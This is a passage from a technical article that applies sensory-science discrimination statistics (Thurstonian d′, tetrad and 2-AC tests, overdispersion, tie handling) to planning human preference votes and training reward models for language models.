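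All of this assumes that d′ is the same in both tests, which isn't guaranteed. A person doing a tetrad has to remember three samples while tasting the fourth. Memories of a taste fade, each new sample interferes with the memory of earlier ones, and the tongue gets tired or adapts. Since d′ is a distance measured in units of noise, any extra noise makes it smaller. For small differences, the tetrad's gain over guessing is twice the triangle's at equal d′, and the gain in each test is proportional to d′ squared. The tetrad therefore stays ahead as long as its d′ is more than 1/√2, or about 71%, of the triangle's, which is a loss of less than 29%.

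Children seemed likely to exceed that limit. Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2012), in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, gave them both tests with the same samples. The measured d′ was lower in the tetrad, but not by enough to cancel the tetrad's advantage. In a trial on beers that differed only slightly, d′ was 15% lower in the tetrad than in the triangle, also well within the limit.

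*The observed variance of dʹ estimates* (Hautus, van Hout and colleagues, 2022) compared the triangle and the tetrad with a 2-AFC in which the judge first tastes a reference sample as a reminder. Seven judges looked for the sample with the most orange essence, at three levels of difficulty that the researchers had adjusted to each judge. The average d′ did not differ significantly between the tests, though with seven judges that is weak evidence that the averages were equal. At the hardest level, estimates of d′ varied significantly less in the 2-AFC than in either of the other tests, but at the easiest level there was no significant difference. The flat curves would lead one to expect this pattern, because where a curve is flat, a small change in the share of right answers becomes a large change in d′.

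The wording of the instructions matters as well. A tetrad works only if assessors sort the four samples into two pairs. Suppose the impressions are 1, 4, 5 and 8. The correct grouping puts 1 with 4 and 5 with 8, but someone who looks for the two most similar samples wrongly pairs 4 with 5. If everyone did this, the tetrad would be roughly as weak as the triangle. *How task instructions affect performance on the unspecified tetrad test* (2018) tested for this mistake by showing 1,857 untrained people four green swatches spaced this way. Roughly 90–95% of them understood four of the five versions of the instructions, including the usual one.

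The specified tetrad produced the result that fits the theory least well. Ennis and Jesionka had advised against this test because they expected the extra samples to cancel its slight advantage over the 2-AFC. Garcia and colleagues compared the two tests on a large scale and found the specified tetrad significantly more sensitive. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that one specified tetrad is more powerful than two 2-AFCs, which use the same number of samples. For a small difference, that would require d′ to be about a fifth larger in the tetrad, although the extra samples should have made it smaller. Perhaps tasting four samples helps people work out what to look for. Garcia and colleagues say the claim needs more investigation, and it seems premature to ask annotators to read four responses at a time based on one experiment with a different kind of sample.

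If a detection test is unavoidable, another way to make it more powerful is to use pairs of samples. Bi and Kuesten (2020), in *Review and development of Thurstonian models for the triangle and duo‐trio methods*, propose versions of the triangle and duo-trio tests that do this, and calculate that these versions are about as powerful as the tetrad. They recommend the paired versions for visual inspection, where fatigue is less of a problem than in tasting, so these tests might suit comparisons of images.

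### Comparing two models

The 2-AFC arithmetic carries over directly to a contest between two language models, in which people vote on pairs of responses to many different prompts. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, writes δ for the margin, the winner's share of the votes minus one half. With 90% power and a 5% two-sided error, which allows for either model to win, the number of votes is about

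n = 2.63/δ²

A model that wins 56% of the votes has a margin of 0.06, so confirming its lead takes about 730 votes. Ties don't count toward this total, because Lee leaves them out.

Lee applied this to Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 6 had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin of those 6 was 0.072, which requires about 500 votes. Lee concludes that contests are often inconclusive because there are too few votes, not because the models are equal. That is sound, but a margin of 0.072 doesn't necessarily mean that people find the responses hard to tell apart. The margin is an average over prompts, so one model may be clearly better at poems and the other at code.

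Lee also argues that a curated set of prompts makes differences easier to detect, because results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, a benchmark with fixed questions. But the margins Lee tabulates don't support this conclusion. The median margin is smaller on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena (0.285 against 0.321), and so is the tenth percentile (0.047 against 0.082). By those figures, close contests are harder to settle on MT-Bench, though its figures come from only 15 pairs of models.

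Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting the observed margin into the formula. This is risky when the models are closely matched. If a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 42% to 70%. The model may be behind, or so far ahead that fewer than 70 votes would be enough. Planning for the smallest margin that would change a decision is safer. For example, a developer who would release a new model only if it won at least 55% of votes would plan for a margin of 0.05, which takes about 1,050 votes.

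### Several answers from one person

So far every judgment has counted as independent. In practice, one annotator usually supplies many of them, and answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, between two answers from one person. If each person gives k answers, the variance of the total is larger than the binomial formula says by a factor of

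1 + (k − 1)ρ

The excess is called overdispersion. Suppose assessors in a 2-AFC test are right 64% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between assessors. Then ρ is 0.10²/(0.64 × 0.36), or about 0.043. If each person does ten tests, the factor is 1.39, and the number of judgments needed rises from 79 to 110.

The beta-binomial model accounts for variation between people. It gives each person their own probability of a right answer, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible distribution between 0 and 1, and estimates the average and spread of these probabilities from the data. In a triangle test it makes little sense for anyone's true rate to be below one third, so Christensen uses a "chance-corrected" version in which the probabilities run only from the guessing rate to 1. Preference data should be analyzed with the ordinary version, because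 someone who likes what most people dislike will choose the popular response less than half the time.

Differences between annotators affect false alarms as well as power. In a discrimination test, if there is no difference between the responses, everyone has the same chance of guessing correctly, so the ordinary binomial test remains valid, as Christensen points out. In a preference test, annotators can have different preferences even when the population is evenly divided, and the ordinary test can then produce too many false alarms. Suppose that eight people each judge ten pairs, and that they come from the evenly divided population described earlier, in which half the people choose the long answer nine times in ten and the other half choose it one time in ten. Under the ordinary test, 48 or more of the 80 votes for long answers would count as evidence of a preference for them. That should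 happen less than 5% of the time, but it would happen about 27% of the time, because five or more of the eight annotators will often be people who like long answers. Here ρ is 0.64, and the 80 votes carry about as much information as 12 independent ones.

An influence that every judgment shares is worse still, because adding annotators doesn't dilute it. Lee calculates that with a margin of 0.05, a correlation of just 0.0001 between all the votes raises the requirement from 1,051 to 1,174, and at 0.001 no number of votes is enough. Lee considers this a worst case and reports that allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference to the Chatbot Arena results. That check offers limited reassurance, because visitors to the site rarely use the same prompt twice, so most prompts have only one vote and there is hardly any correlation within prompts to find. It also doesn't allow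 for correlation between votes by the same visitor.

Linander (2018), in *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, argues that sensory scientists often ignore individuals in their analysis and so can draw the wrong conclusions about products. She proposes a mixed model that estimates both the average d′ between two products and how much it varies between assessors. For preference labels, this would also identify annotators whose preferences consistently differ from the others'. The model requires a record of who gave each label, so anyone collecting preferences should keep annotator IDs even if the first analysis won't use them.

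### Showing that a difference is small

A developer who replaces a model with a cheaper one may want to show that there is no meaningful difference in how clear their answers are. A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show this, because it can easily miss a real one. With 20 judgments in a 2-AFC, the pass mark is 15. If d′ is 0.5, the results reach that mark only 21% of the time, so nearly four in five developers who took a non-significant result as proof of equality would be wrong. Collecting fewer judgments, or collecting them less carefully, makes this mistake more likely.

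A similarity test removes that incentive by reversing the burden of proof. The developer first sets a limit, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and the test starts from the assumption that the real difference is at least that large. Only a score too low to fit that assumption counts as evidence of similarity. With a limit of 0.5 and 80 judgments in a 2-AFC, the possible results fall into three groups:

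| Right answers out of 80 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 48 or more | There is a difference |
| 44 to 47 | Neither a difference nor similarity has been shown |
| 43 or fewer | Any difference is smaller than a d′ of 0.5 |

An equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for d′ and check whether its upper end lies below the limit.

The similarity test needs 77 judgments for 80% power if the true difference is zero, about as many as it takes to detect a d′ of 0.5. It needs 316 if there is a small, acceptable difference with a d′ of 0.25. Christensen describes a similar drop in power for a duo-trio test of 100 judgments, where the limit is that a third of people can tell the samples apart. The test has 96% power if nobody can, but only 38% if a fifth of people can. That limit is also very generous, since it corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, at which people would choose correctly 86%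 of the time in a 2-AFC. A similarity result shows only that the difference is within the limit, so the limit has to be reported with it.

With preference votes, either response could be the better one, so the developer has to rule out a difference in both directions with two one-sided tests. This raises the number of judgments needed from 77 to about 108. Variation between people is also a bigger problem in a similarity test. The test tries to reject the assumption that a real difference exists, and if one does exist, people can vary in how well they perceive it. Christensen cautions that the ordinary binomial test may then make it too easy to conclude that the responses are similar. Even a correct result applies only to the average, and half the users might still be annoyed by the switch.

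## Allowing ties and asking how much better

A forced binary choice shows which response an annotator favoured, but not by how much. A developer could recover some of that information by adding a "no difference" option or by asking how much better the chosen response is. The annotator has already read both responses, so the extra answer takes little time. On close pairs, however, the possible gain is modest, and it can disappear if annotators use the extra answers inconsistently.

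### A threshold for "no difference"

Sensory scientists call a 2-AFC with a "no difference" option a 2-AC (two-alternative choice). Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012) point out in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* that it is technically identical to a preference test with a "no preference" option, so the same model applies to both.

That model adds a single number to Thurstone's. The assessor feels some difference between the two impressions. If it is smaller than a threshold τ (tau) in either direction, the assessor answers "no difference", and otherwise picks the stronger sample. With τ in the same units as d′, and B the stronger sample:

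P(A) = Φ((−τ − d′)/√2)

P(no difference) = Φ((τ − d′)/√2) − Φ((−τ − d′)/√2)

P(B) = 1 − Φ((τ − d′)/√2)

When τ is 0.5 and d′ is 1, 14% of answers are for A, 22% are for "no difference" and 64% are for B. When τ is zero, nobody answers "no difference" and the formulas reduce to those of the 2-AFC.

Analysts can also work backwards from the answers. In their *R-companion to* the paper, the same authors use an example with ten answers: two for A, two for "no difference" and six for B. The calculation takes four steps:

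1. Add up the shares from the A end. A has 20%, and A and "no difference" together have 40%.
2. Find the points on a standard bell curve with 20% and 40% of the area below them. These are −0.842 and −0.253.
3. Multiply by √2, the standard deviation of the felt difference. This gives −1.190 for −τ − d′ and −0.358 for τ − d′.
4. Half the distance between those two numbers is τ, which is 0.416. Then d′ is 1.190 − 0.416, or 0.774.

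Ten answers are far too few for a useful estimate. The standard error of d′ is about 0.54, so the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

τ can't be worked out from the share of ties alone. In another invented example from the companion, 100 women split 20–20–60 and 100 men split 10–20–70. Both groups chose "no difference" 20% of the time, but the estimates of τ are 0.42 for the women and 0.54 for the men. The men perceived a larger difference (a d′ of 1.28 against 0.77), so their threshold had to be wider to produce the same share of ties. The gap in τ is well within sampling error for groups of this size, but the same ambiguity affects any comparison of tie rates between annotators or kinds of prompt.

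If the model is right, d′ should be the same with the tie option (2-AC) as without it (2-AFC). *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models using both a model system* (2004) tested this with salt solutions of different strengths. The average d′ was 1.66 in the 2-AFC and 1.54 in the 2-AC, not a significant difference (p = 0.46). A second experiment compared sparkling waters at three levels of carbonation. The three pairs had a d′ of 1.7, 0.8 and 1.2 in the 2-AFC, and 1.7, 0.7 and 1.0 in the 2-AC. None of these differences was significant either, though the 2-AC estimate was never higher.

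### More answers on the same scale

Strength ratings only require adding more thresholds. For example, annotators might answer "about the same" when the felt difference is below 0.54, "slightly better" when it is between 0.54 and 1.76, and "much better" when it is above 1.76.

| Answer | Equal responses | B better, d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 11% | 6% |
| A slightly better | 24% | 18% |
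| About the same | 30% | 28% |
| B slightly better | 24% | 30% |
| B much better | 11% | 19% |

When d′ is 0.5, 77% of the "much better" answers favour the better response, compared with 63% of the "slightly better" answers. A forced choice would count both kinds of answer equally. Statisticians call this model a cumulative probit, and general statistical software can fit it. Training a reward model on these answers requires a different loss function, which a later section covers.

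Sureness ratings also produce ordered answers. The annotator picks a response and adds "sure" or "not sure", which gives four categories and no tie. Sensory scientists summarise such ratings with the R-index. Suppose an assessor tastes ten cups of A and ten of B, one at a time, and names each one:

| Answer | B cups | A cups |
|---|---|---|
| B, sure | 5 | 1 |
| B, not sure | 2 | 2 |
| A, not sure | 2 | 2 |
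| A, sure | 1 | 5 |

Pairing every B cup with every A cup gives 100 pairs. The B cup received the more B-like answer in 69 of them, and the two cups received the same answer in 18. Counting each tie as half gives an R-index of 78%, which estimates how often the assessor would be right in a 2-AFC and corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. The R-index itself uses only the order of the answers, so it doesn't assume a bell curve or evenly spaced categories.

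In Thurstone's model, an annotator's confidence and strength of preference both increase with the perceived difference between two responses, so either can stand in for the other. But an annotator comparing text may be certain that one of two near-identical emails is better because the other has a typo, and still think it only slightly better. A scale that mixes labels like "definitely better" and "slightly better" would leave annotators to guess whether the developer wants to know how sure they are or how much better the response is.

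A degree-of-difference rating is less suitable. Raters judge how different two samples are, but not which one is better, so the rating, like the triangle test, is weak at detecting small differences. In *A Thurstonian comparison of the Tetrad and Degree of Difference tests*, Ennis and Christensen (2014) calculated that the tetrad is more powerful and more precise than this rating for differences of the size that matters in consumer research, unless the tetrad's two extra samples add a lot of noise.

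### The most a finer answer can add

The value of an extra category depends on how much it improves the estimate of the true difference. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is the precision (one divided by the variance) that each answer contributes. Let m be the true difference in units of the standard deviation of the felt difference, so that m = d′/√2. If annotators could report the felt difference exactly, each report would contribute 1. When they answer in categories, the contribution is

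I = sum over the answers of (rate at which the answer's probability changes with m)² / (the answer's probability)

In a forced choice between equal responses, each answer has a probability of 1/2. As m moves away from zero, that probability changes at a rate equal to the height of the bell curve at its centre, 0.399. So I = 2 × 0.399²/0.5 ≈ 0.637 (exactly 2/π). The forced choice therefore keeps about 64% of the information, even though it records only the direction of the felt difference.

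Now add a tie option, with thresholds at −c and +c. Near m = 0, a small change in m barely changes the number of ties, because the tie region gains on one side what it loses on the other. Ties therefore contribute nothing to the sum. Each of the other two answers has a probability of 1 − Φ(c), which changes at a rate of φ(c), so

I = 2φ(c)² / [1 − Φ(c)]

The maximum is 0.81, when c is about 0.61. A tie doesn't show which response is better, but offering ties helps because it removes the least reliable votes from the other two answers.

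Annotators reach that maximum when they call 46% of equal pairs ties. If they call only 20% of them ties, the figure drops to 75%. If they call more than about 78% of them ties, the three-way answer carries less information than a forced choice.

Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise. Each exact report would then contribute 1/3 unit of information and each forced choice 1/4, so a forced choice already keeps three quarters of the information. The table gives the best case for each number of answer options.

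| Answers offered | Kept, normal noise | Gain over forced choice | Kept, logistic noise | Gain over forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 81% | 1.27 | 89% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 88% | 1.39 | 94% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 | 96% | 1.28 |
| 8 | 97% | 1.52 | 98% | 1.31 |
| Exact report | 100% | 1.57 | 100% | 1.33 |

On any rating scale, one judgment of a close pair gives at most as much information as π/2 (about 1.57) forced choices, or 4/3 under the Bradley–Terry model's assumption. Detecting a d′ of 0.5 with 80% power would take 79 forced choices, about 62 three-way answers, about 55 five-way answers, or 50 perfect reports of the difference raters felt.

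Most of the gain from adding answer categories comes from the first few, so going beyond six would add little. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (2020) also recommends offering people no more than six alternatives, because visual attention is limited.

The ceiling applies only when d′ is near zero. At a d′ of 2, a perfect report would be worth about 3.4 forced choices, because 92% of the forced choices go the same way and so reveal little about the size of the gap. Strength ratings therefore help most on pairs that are not close.

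### Why the gain may not appear

These calculations assume that everyone uses the same thresholds, but thresholds vary between people. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave identical grapefruit juices to 96 American and 192 Japanese consumers. The Americans chose "no preference" 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%. In the 2-AC model, those rates imply a τ of about 0.43 for the Americans and 0.16 for the Japanese.

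A mixture like this does little harm when people judge the same pair. Pooling equal numbers of both groups would lose less than 1% of the information about which juice is better. The mixture does more harm when different people judge different pairs, as they usually do in preference datasets. If one annotator says "much better" freely and another almost never does, the first annotator's pairs will appear to have wider gaps. Similarly, if one annotator's standard for "much better" rises over a long session, the later pairs will look closer than the earlier ones.

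Estimating thresholds for each annotator can correct for this, but it requires many answers per person. With ten answers split 2–2–6, the standard error of the threshold τ is 0.27, nearly two thirds of the estimate. Christensen and colleagues also fitted a mixed model to repeated yoghurt preferences, in which d′ varies between consumers but τ is the same for everyone. An audit of strength ratings would need a model in which the thresholds vary too.

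A more complicated question could also make judgments noisier. Information is proportional to the square of d′, so an 11% fall in d′ would cancel the advantage of an ideal tie option, and a 17% fall would cancel that of a five-point scale. In the salt experiment, d′ was 7% lower with the tie option. In two of the sparkling-water pairs, it was roughly 13% and 17% lower, calculated from rounded figures. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the experiments were too imprecise to rule out a loss large enough to matter.

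Research on image quality gives some reason to prefer forced choice. Mantiuk compared four methods, including forced choice and similarity judgements, in which people also rate how large the difference is. Forced choice had the smallest measurement variance and, with a moderate number of conditions, took the least time. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), observers who had to choose judged the uncompressed image better 66.8% of the time, and an ordinal rating scale was significantly less able to detect such small differences.

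A strength rating also shows which response the rater prefers, so it should give at least as much information as a forced choice, unless asking for the strength interferes with raters' judgment or the scale lets them avoid choosing. Asking raters to choose first and rate the strength afterwards would guard against both problems. The developer could then ignore the strength ratings if they turned out to be unreliable.

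### Should annotators be able to call a tie?

The usual objection to a tie option is that people will use it to avoid effort. If annotators click "tie" without thinking on more than about 21% of the close pairs they would otherwise have judged properly, the tie option loses its advantage over forced choice, even if they use ideal thresholds for calling a tie on the rest. Taste tests often have the opposite problem. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that a sizable proportion of people report a preference between identical samples even when they can answer "no preference".

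Analysts must also decide how to count ties. The market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham say that analysts commonly split ties evenly, split them in proportion to the other votes, or drop them. Baumgardner and Tatham recommend treating "prefer A", "prefer B" and "no preference" as three separate outcomes. For example, if 48 people prefer B, 32 prefer A and 20 have no preference, B's lead would count as significant if its z-score were above 1.96.

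| Treatment of the 20 ties | Votes for B and A | z |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate outcomes | 48 and 32, with 20 ties | 1.79 |
| Drop them | 48 and 32 | 1.79 |
| Split evenly | 58 and 42 | 1.60 |
| Split in proportion | 60 and 40 | 2.00 |

Only the proportional split produces a significant preference, and it does so by adding 20 votes that nobody cast. When 20% of answers are ties, this method raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 8%, and at 40% ties the rate reaches 13%. Baumgardner and Tatham call the method especially dangerous. An even split has the opposite effect, making real differences harder to detect.

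Dropping ties is safe when testing which response wins, but not when estimating how much better it is. With the 2–2–6 counts, dropping the two ties leaves six of eight votes for B, which the 2-AFC formula converts to a d′ of 0.95. The 2-AC model, which keeps the ties, gives 0.77. A reward model trained only on the decisive votes would overstate the gap in the same way.

The case for ties begins with a limit on what forced choices can reveal. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that they cannot show how many judgments were really ties. Suppose 60% of forced choices favour A, and annotators who feel no difference toss a mental coin. All of the following groups would produce that result:

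| Prefer A | Feel no difference | Prefer B | Forced votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% + 0% = 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% + 20% = 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% + 40% = 60% |

In general, if a is the chance that someone who feels a tie picks A, the share of votes for A is

q = P(A) + a × P(tie)

The developer observes only *q*. Raising P(tie) by some amount and lowering P(A) by *a* times that amount leaves *q* unchanged, so countless mixtures fit the data equally well. More forced votes give a more precise estimate of *q* but cannot distinguish between the mixtures. The proof also covers the simpler case in which the record omits ties. In that case, splits of 60–0–40 and 6–90–4 (A–tie–B) both show A winning 60% of the recorded votes.

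Zhang, Meng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated comparisons, a fifth of them ties. They ran their statistical model once with the tie labels intact and once with each tie randomly relabeled A or B. With the labels intact, the error in the tie parameter fell to roughly 0.1 and the bias in the estimated share of ties disappeared. With the ties relabeled, the error was about ten times as large, and the model still underestimated the probability of a tie by about 0.1 after all 1,000 comparisons. The data were simulated from the model's own assumptions, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show how real annotators use a tie button.

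Their real data can't fill that gap, because nobody who rated it had a tie option. The data come from SummEval, a dataset of news summaries rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. To get pairwise labels, the researchers averaged each person's four ratings of a summary and recorded a tie when two averages were equal. Experts tied on 15.9% of pairs and crowdworkers on 13.9%, which the researchers take as a sign that both groups interpret the tie option similarly.

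How much the proof matters depends on what a tie is. In Thurstone's model, a pair is a tie only relative to the threshold, τ, that a particular annotator applies. Forced choices can't reveal τ, but they can still reveal d′, which is what a reward model's score gap represents. A developer needs the tie option to learn how often users would see no difference, but may not need it to measure only the gap.

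### Are forced guesses better than chance?

Thurstone's model assumes that annotators who would have called a tie still lean slightly towards the better response when they have to choose. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) assumes instead that an undecided person guesses, and that the guess may favour one position. Forced choices then mix real judgments with guesses, and the analyst can't tell a habit of guessing "left" from a shifted threshold. In the paper's simulations, three-way answers gave more accurate estimates than forced choices from the same number of trials.

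However, the simulated observers were undecided on at least 84% of equal pairs, because García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana drew each threshold from between 2 and 4 times the noise in a single impression. The advantage would be smaller for people who rarely feel undecided. There is also evidence against the guessing assumption. In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, a standard model with no undecided state beat the indecision model in all but one of 19 sets of biased choices, after a penalty for the indecision model's extra parameters.

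*Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that allows a more direct check. Online workers saw two images of scattered dots and said which had more. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340. Each of the 235 people in the final analysis did 40 comparisons with a "not sure" option and 40 without.

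They answered "not sure" only 10% of the time, and 14% of the time when the images differed by two dots. They were right in 71.7% of comparisons when forced to choose, and in 70.3% when they could answer "not sure", counting each "not sure" as half right. If people judged the other pairs equally well in both formats, they were right on about 65% of the forced guesses that replaced a "not sure". The 95% interval is roughly 52% to 77%, and should probably be wider because it treats answers from the same person as independent. Still, these guesses look better than chance, so splitting ties evenly would throw away some information.

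Jenadeleh and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about the "not sure" option. Including it gave a better-fitting curve and a higher rank correlation between accuracy and the number of dots (0.87 against 0.83). They describe the improvement in correlation as a medium effect (0.79), but they calculated this across 1,000 random resamplings of the same participants, which makes it closer to a z-score than to an ordinary effect size. Read as z-scores, the gains in fit and correlation are both within one standard error of zero. The option also made the estimate of the smallest noticeable difference slightly less precise, widening the confidence interval from 3.11 to 3.40 dots.

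The benefit to the workers was small too. Median mental demand fell from 77.5 to 75 on a 100-point scale, while median overall workload was 57.5 in both formats. However, the researchers cite an earlier hearing-aid study in which people repeated their answers more consistently when they could say they weren't sure.

### Interpreting a tie

Even a sincere tie is easy to misread, but there is some evidence on how to interpret one. Balcombe and Fraser (2009), in *A General Treatment of Non-Response Data From Choice Experiments Using Logit Models*, found that people choosing between foods with different nutrient contents were more likely to answer "don't know" when the options were similar. This supports treating "don't know" answers as evidence that two options are close.

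Two language models can tie often without being equally good, since a strong model and a weak one will both answer an easy question correctly, such as what the capital of France is. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena were draws, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that models with similar ratings drew barely more often than models further apart. The kind of query mattered more. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, as rated by GPT-4.1.

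Chatbot Arena counts a draw as one win and one loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together. When Tang and colleagues left the ratings unchanged after draws, the ratings predicted later votes better, by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% depending on the rating system. This is a reason to be careful with ties when ranking models, but not when training a reward model, because the training labels compare two particular responses, and two correct answers to an easy question are close in quality.

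A developer can force a decision and still allow ties by asking two questions. The annotator could first pick the better response, then say whether it is much better, slightly better or not really different. The first answer records even a slight preference, and the second records any tie. Annotators could still click "not really different" to save effort, but they would already have picked a response.

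## Training a reward model on ties and strength ratings

The standard Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner and a loser, so it can't use ties, and it treats "slightly better" the same as "much better". A developer who has collected ties and strength ratings must either discard that information or train with a different loss. Several teams have compared the alternatives, but most of the gains they report are small, and it is seldom clear whether the gains come from close pairs.

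### One "slightly better" answer, six treatments

Take the pair that the reward model scores at 1.2 for A and 0.3 for B, a gap g of 0.9, and suppose an annotator calls A slightly better. Let σ(x) stand for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer can:

- keep the binary label and ignore the strength, with the usual loss −ln σ(g)
- drop the pair
- use a soft label, which counts the answer as a fraction p of a vote for A and 1 − p of a vote for B: −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g)
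- add a margin m, which demands a wider gap: −ln σ(g − m)
- multiply the usual loss by a weight w: −w ln σ(g)
- fit ordered categories, in which each answer covers the range between two thresholds: −ln [σ(upper − g) − σ(lower − g)]

The last of these is the logistic version of the cumulative probit model. Thresholds of 0.6 and 2.1 for "slightly better" give nearly the same mix of answers as the earlier five-way example. Developers have used the other values in the table for "slightly better". The gap widens when the push is positive and narrows when it is negative.

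| Treatment | Loss for "A slightly better" | Push at a gap of 0.9 | Push at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | −ln σ(g) | +0.29 | +0.12 |
| Dropped pair | none | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | −0.75 ln σ(g) − 0.25 ln σ(−g) | +0.04 | −0.13 |
| Margin of 1 | −ln σ(g − 1) | +0.52 | +0.27 |
| Weight of 1 | −1 × ln σ(g) | +0.29 | +0.12 |
| Ordered categories | −ln [σ(2.1 − g) − σ(0.6 − g)] | +0.19 | −0.28 |

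For a "slightly better" label, the soft-label loss widens the gap between the two responses' rewards until it reaches 1.10, and the ordered loss widens it until 1.35. Above those values, both losses narrow the gap. With the other losses, a single label taken alone would widen the gap indefinitely. Oddly, adding a margin makes a "slightly better" label widen the gap more strongly than a plain binary label would, though less strongly than a "much better" label, which gets a larger margin.

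A soft label can also come from several annotators. If eight out of ten choose A, p is 0.8, and the loss equals the average loss over the ten individual votes. Zhang and colleagues did this with the MultiPref votes, which made their model less overconfident but no better at identifying the pairs annotators disagreed on.

The treatments look very different with a single label, but much less so when many people have rated each pair. The next table shows the gap each treatment would converge to if many annotators used the thresholds from the five-way example.

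| Treatment | Learned gap, d′ = 0.5 | Learned gap, d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced binary choice | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Ordered categories, right thresholds | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Ties dropped, strength ignored | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Ties and "slightly better" dropped | 1.22 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Ties dropped, weights of 1 and 3 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| Ties dropped, margins of 1 and 3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

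In every row but the last, the second gap is about twice the first. So these treatments stretch or shrink the whole scale while barely changing the ratio between the gaps. A uniform stretch doesn't affect the results of a benchmark that checks only which response scores higher. It does affect RLHF, because developers balance the reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but they can adjust the penalty to compensate. All this assumes that annotators share the same thresholds.

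A better loss can reduce noise. When two responses are equally good, the five answers together keep 92% of the information in the difference an annotator felt. Dropping the ties loses none of this information, because a tie favours neither response. Dropping "slightly better" as well leaves 63%, about as much as a forced choice on every pair.

### What a soft label assumes

Someone has to choose a number for each strength rating, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose that the label's value, averaged over annotators, should equal the share of people who would prefer response A. They suggest putting the number into the guidelines, so that an annotator answers "slightly better" when about 75% of people would prefer that response.

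They prove that if the rule holds, a finer scale lowers the model's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model could fit random labels. The idea behind the proof is that a finer label has the same average as a binary one but varies less, so the model has less noise to memorise.

Annotators who behave as Thurstone described wouldn't quite follow the rule. At a d′ of 0.5, the soft labels in the table average 0.60, while annotators who are forced to choose pick the better response 64% of the time. This mismatch is mostly harmless because it shrinks all gaps by roughly 30%.

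Liu and colleagues also tested the idea, but with simulated annotators. They took about 80,000 pairs from a public dataset and scored the responses with a strong reward model with 27 billion parameters. From the scores they derived the share of people who would prefer response A in each pair, which they treated as the true share. They used these shares to generate binary, three-level and five-level labels, and trained two small models five times on each kind. The scores below are from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a good and a bad response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the good response higher.

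| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Going from binary to five levels added less than half a point on new pairs from the training dataset, though a gain of more than three points from adding a tie option would be worth having.

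The simulation also gave its annotators more insight than people have. Suppose 52% of people prefer A. The simulated three-way annotator calls that pair a tie 96% of the time, answers "A" the other 4%, and never answers "B". One such label estimates the 52% as precisely as 26 binary labels. A person's rating of a close pair can't give more information than about 1.57 binary labels, so three-way answers from real people should help far less on close pairs.

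Another experiment used 32,768 labels in every run, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were ties. Up to 75%, accuracy on RewardBench varied by a point or two with no clear trend. When all the labels were ties, both models fell to chance or below, since a model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same score.

The ties corrected overconfidence. With a quarter of the labels tied, the loss measured against the true shares fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for the Llama model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. It is less clear whether the models learned anything from the ties about which response was better. In the 75% condition, the remaining 8,192 decisive labels may have been enough for the models to learn this, and a run with only those labels would have settled the question.

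### What strength ratings add on real data

Results with human ratings are more modest. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators score each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities, then compare the two on a six-point scale, with "much better" for one response or the other at each end. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. They then trained 70-billion-parameter models on the same pairs, using either the individual scores or the comparisons. The "Chat-Hard" part of RewardBench contrasts good responses with great ones.

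| Training signal | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, binary | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons with margins of 1 to 3 | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons with weights of 1 to 3 | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Individual helpfulness scores | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 |

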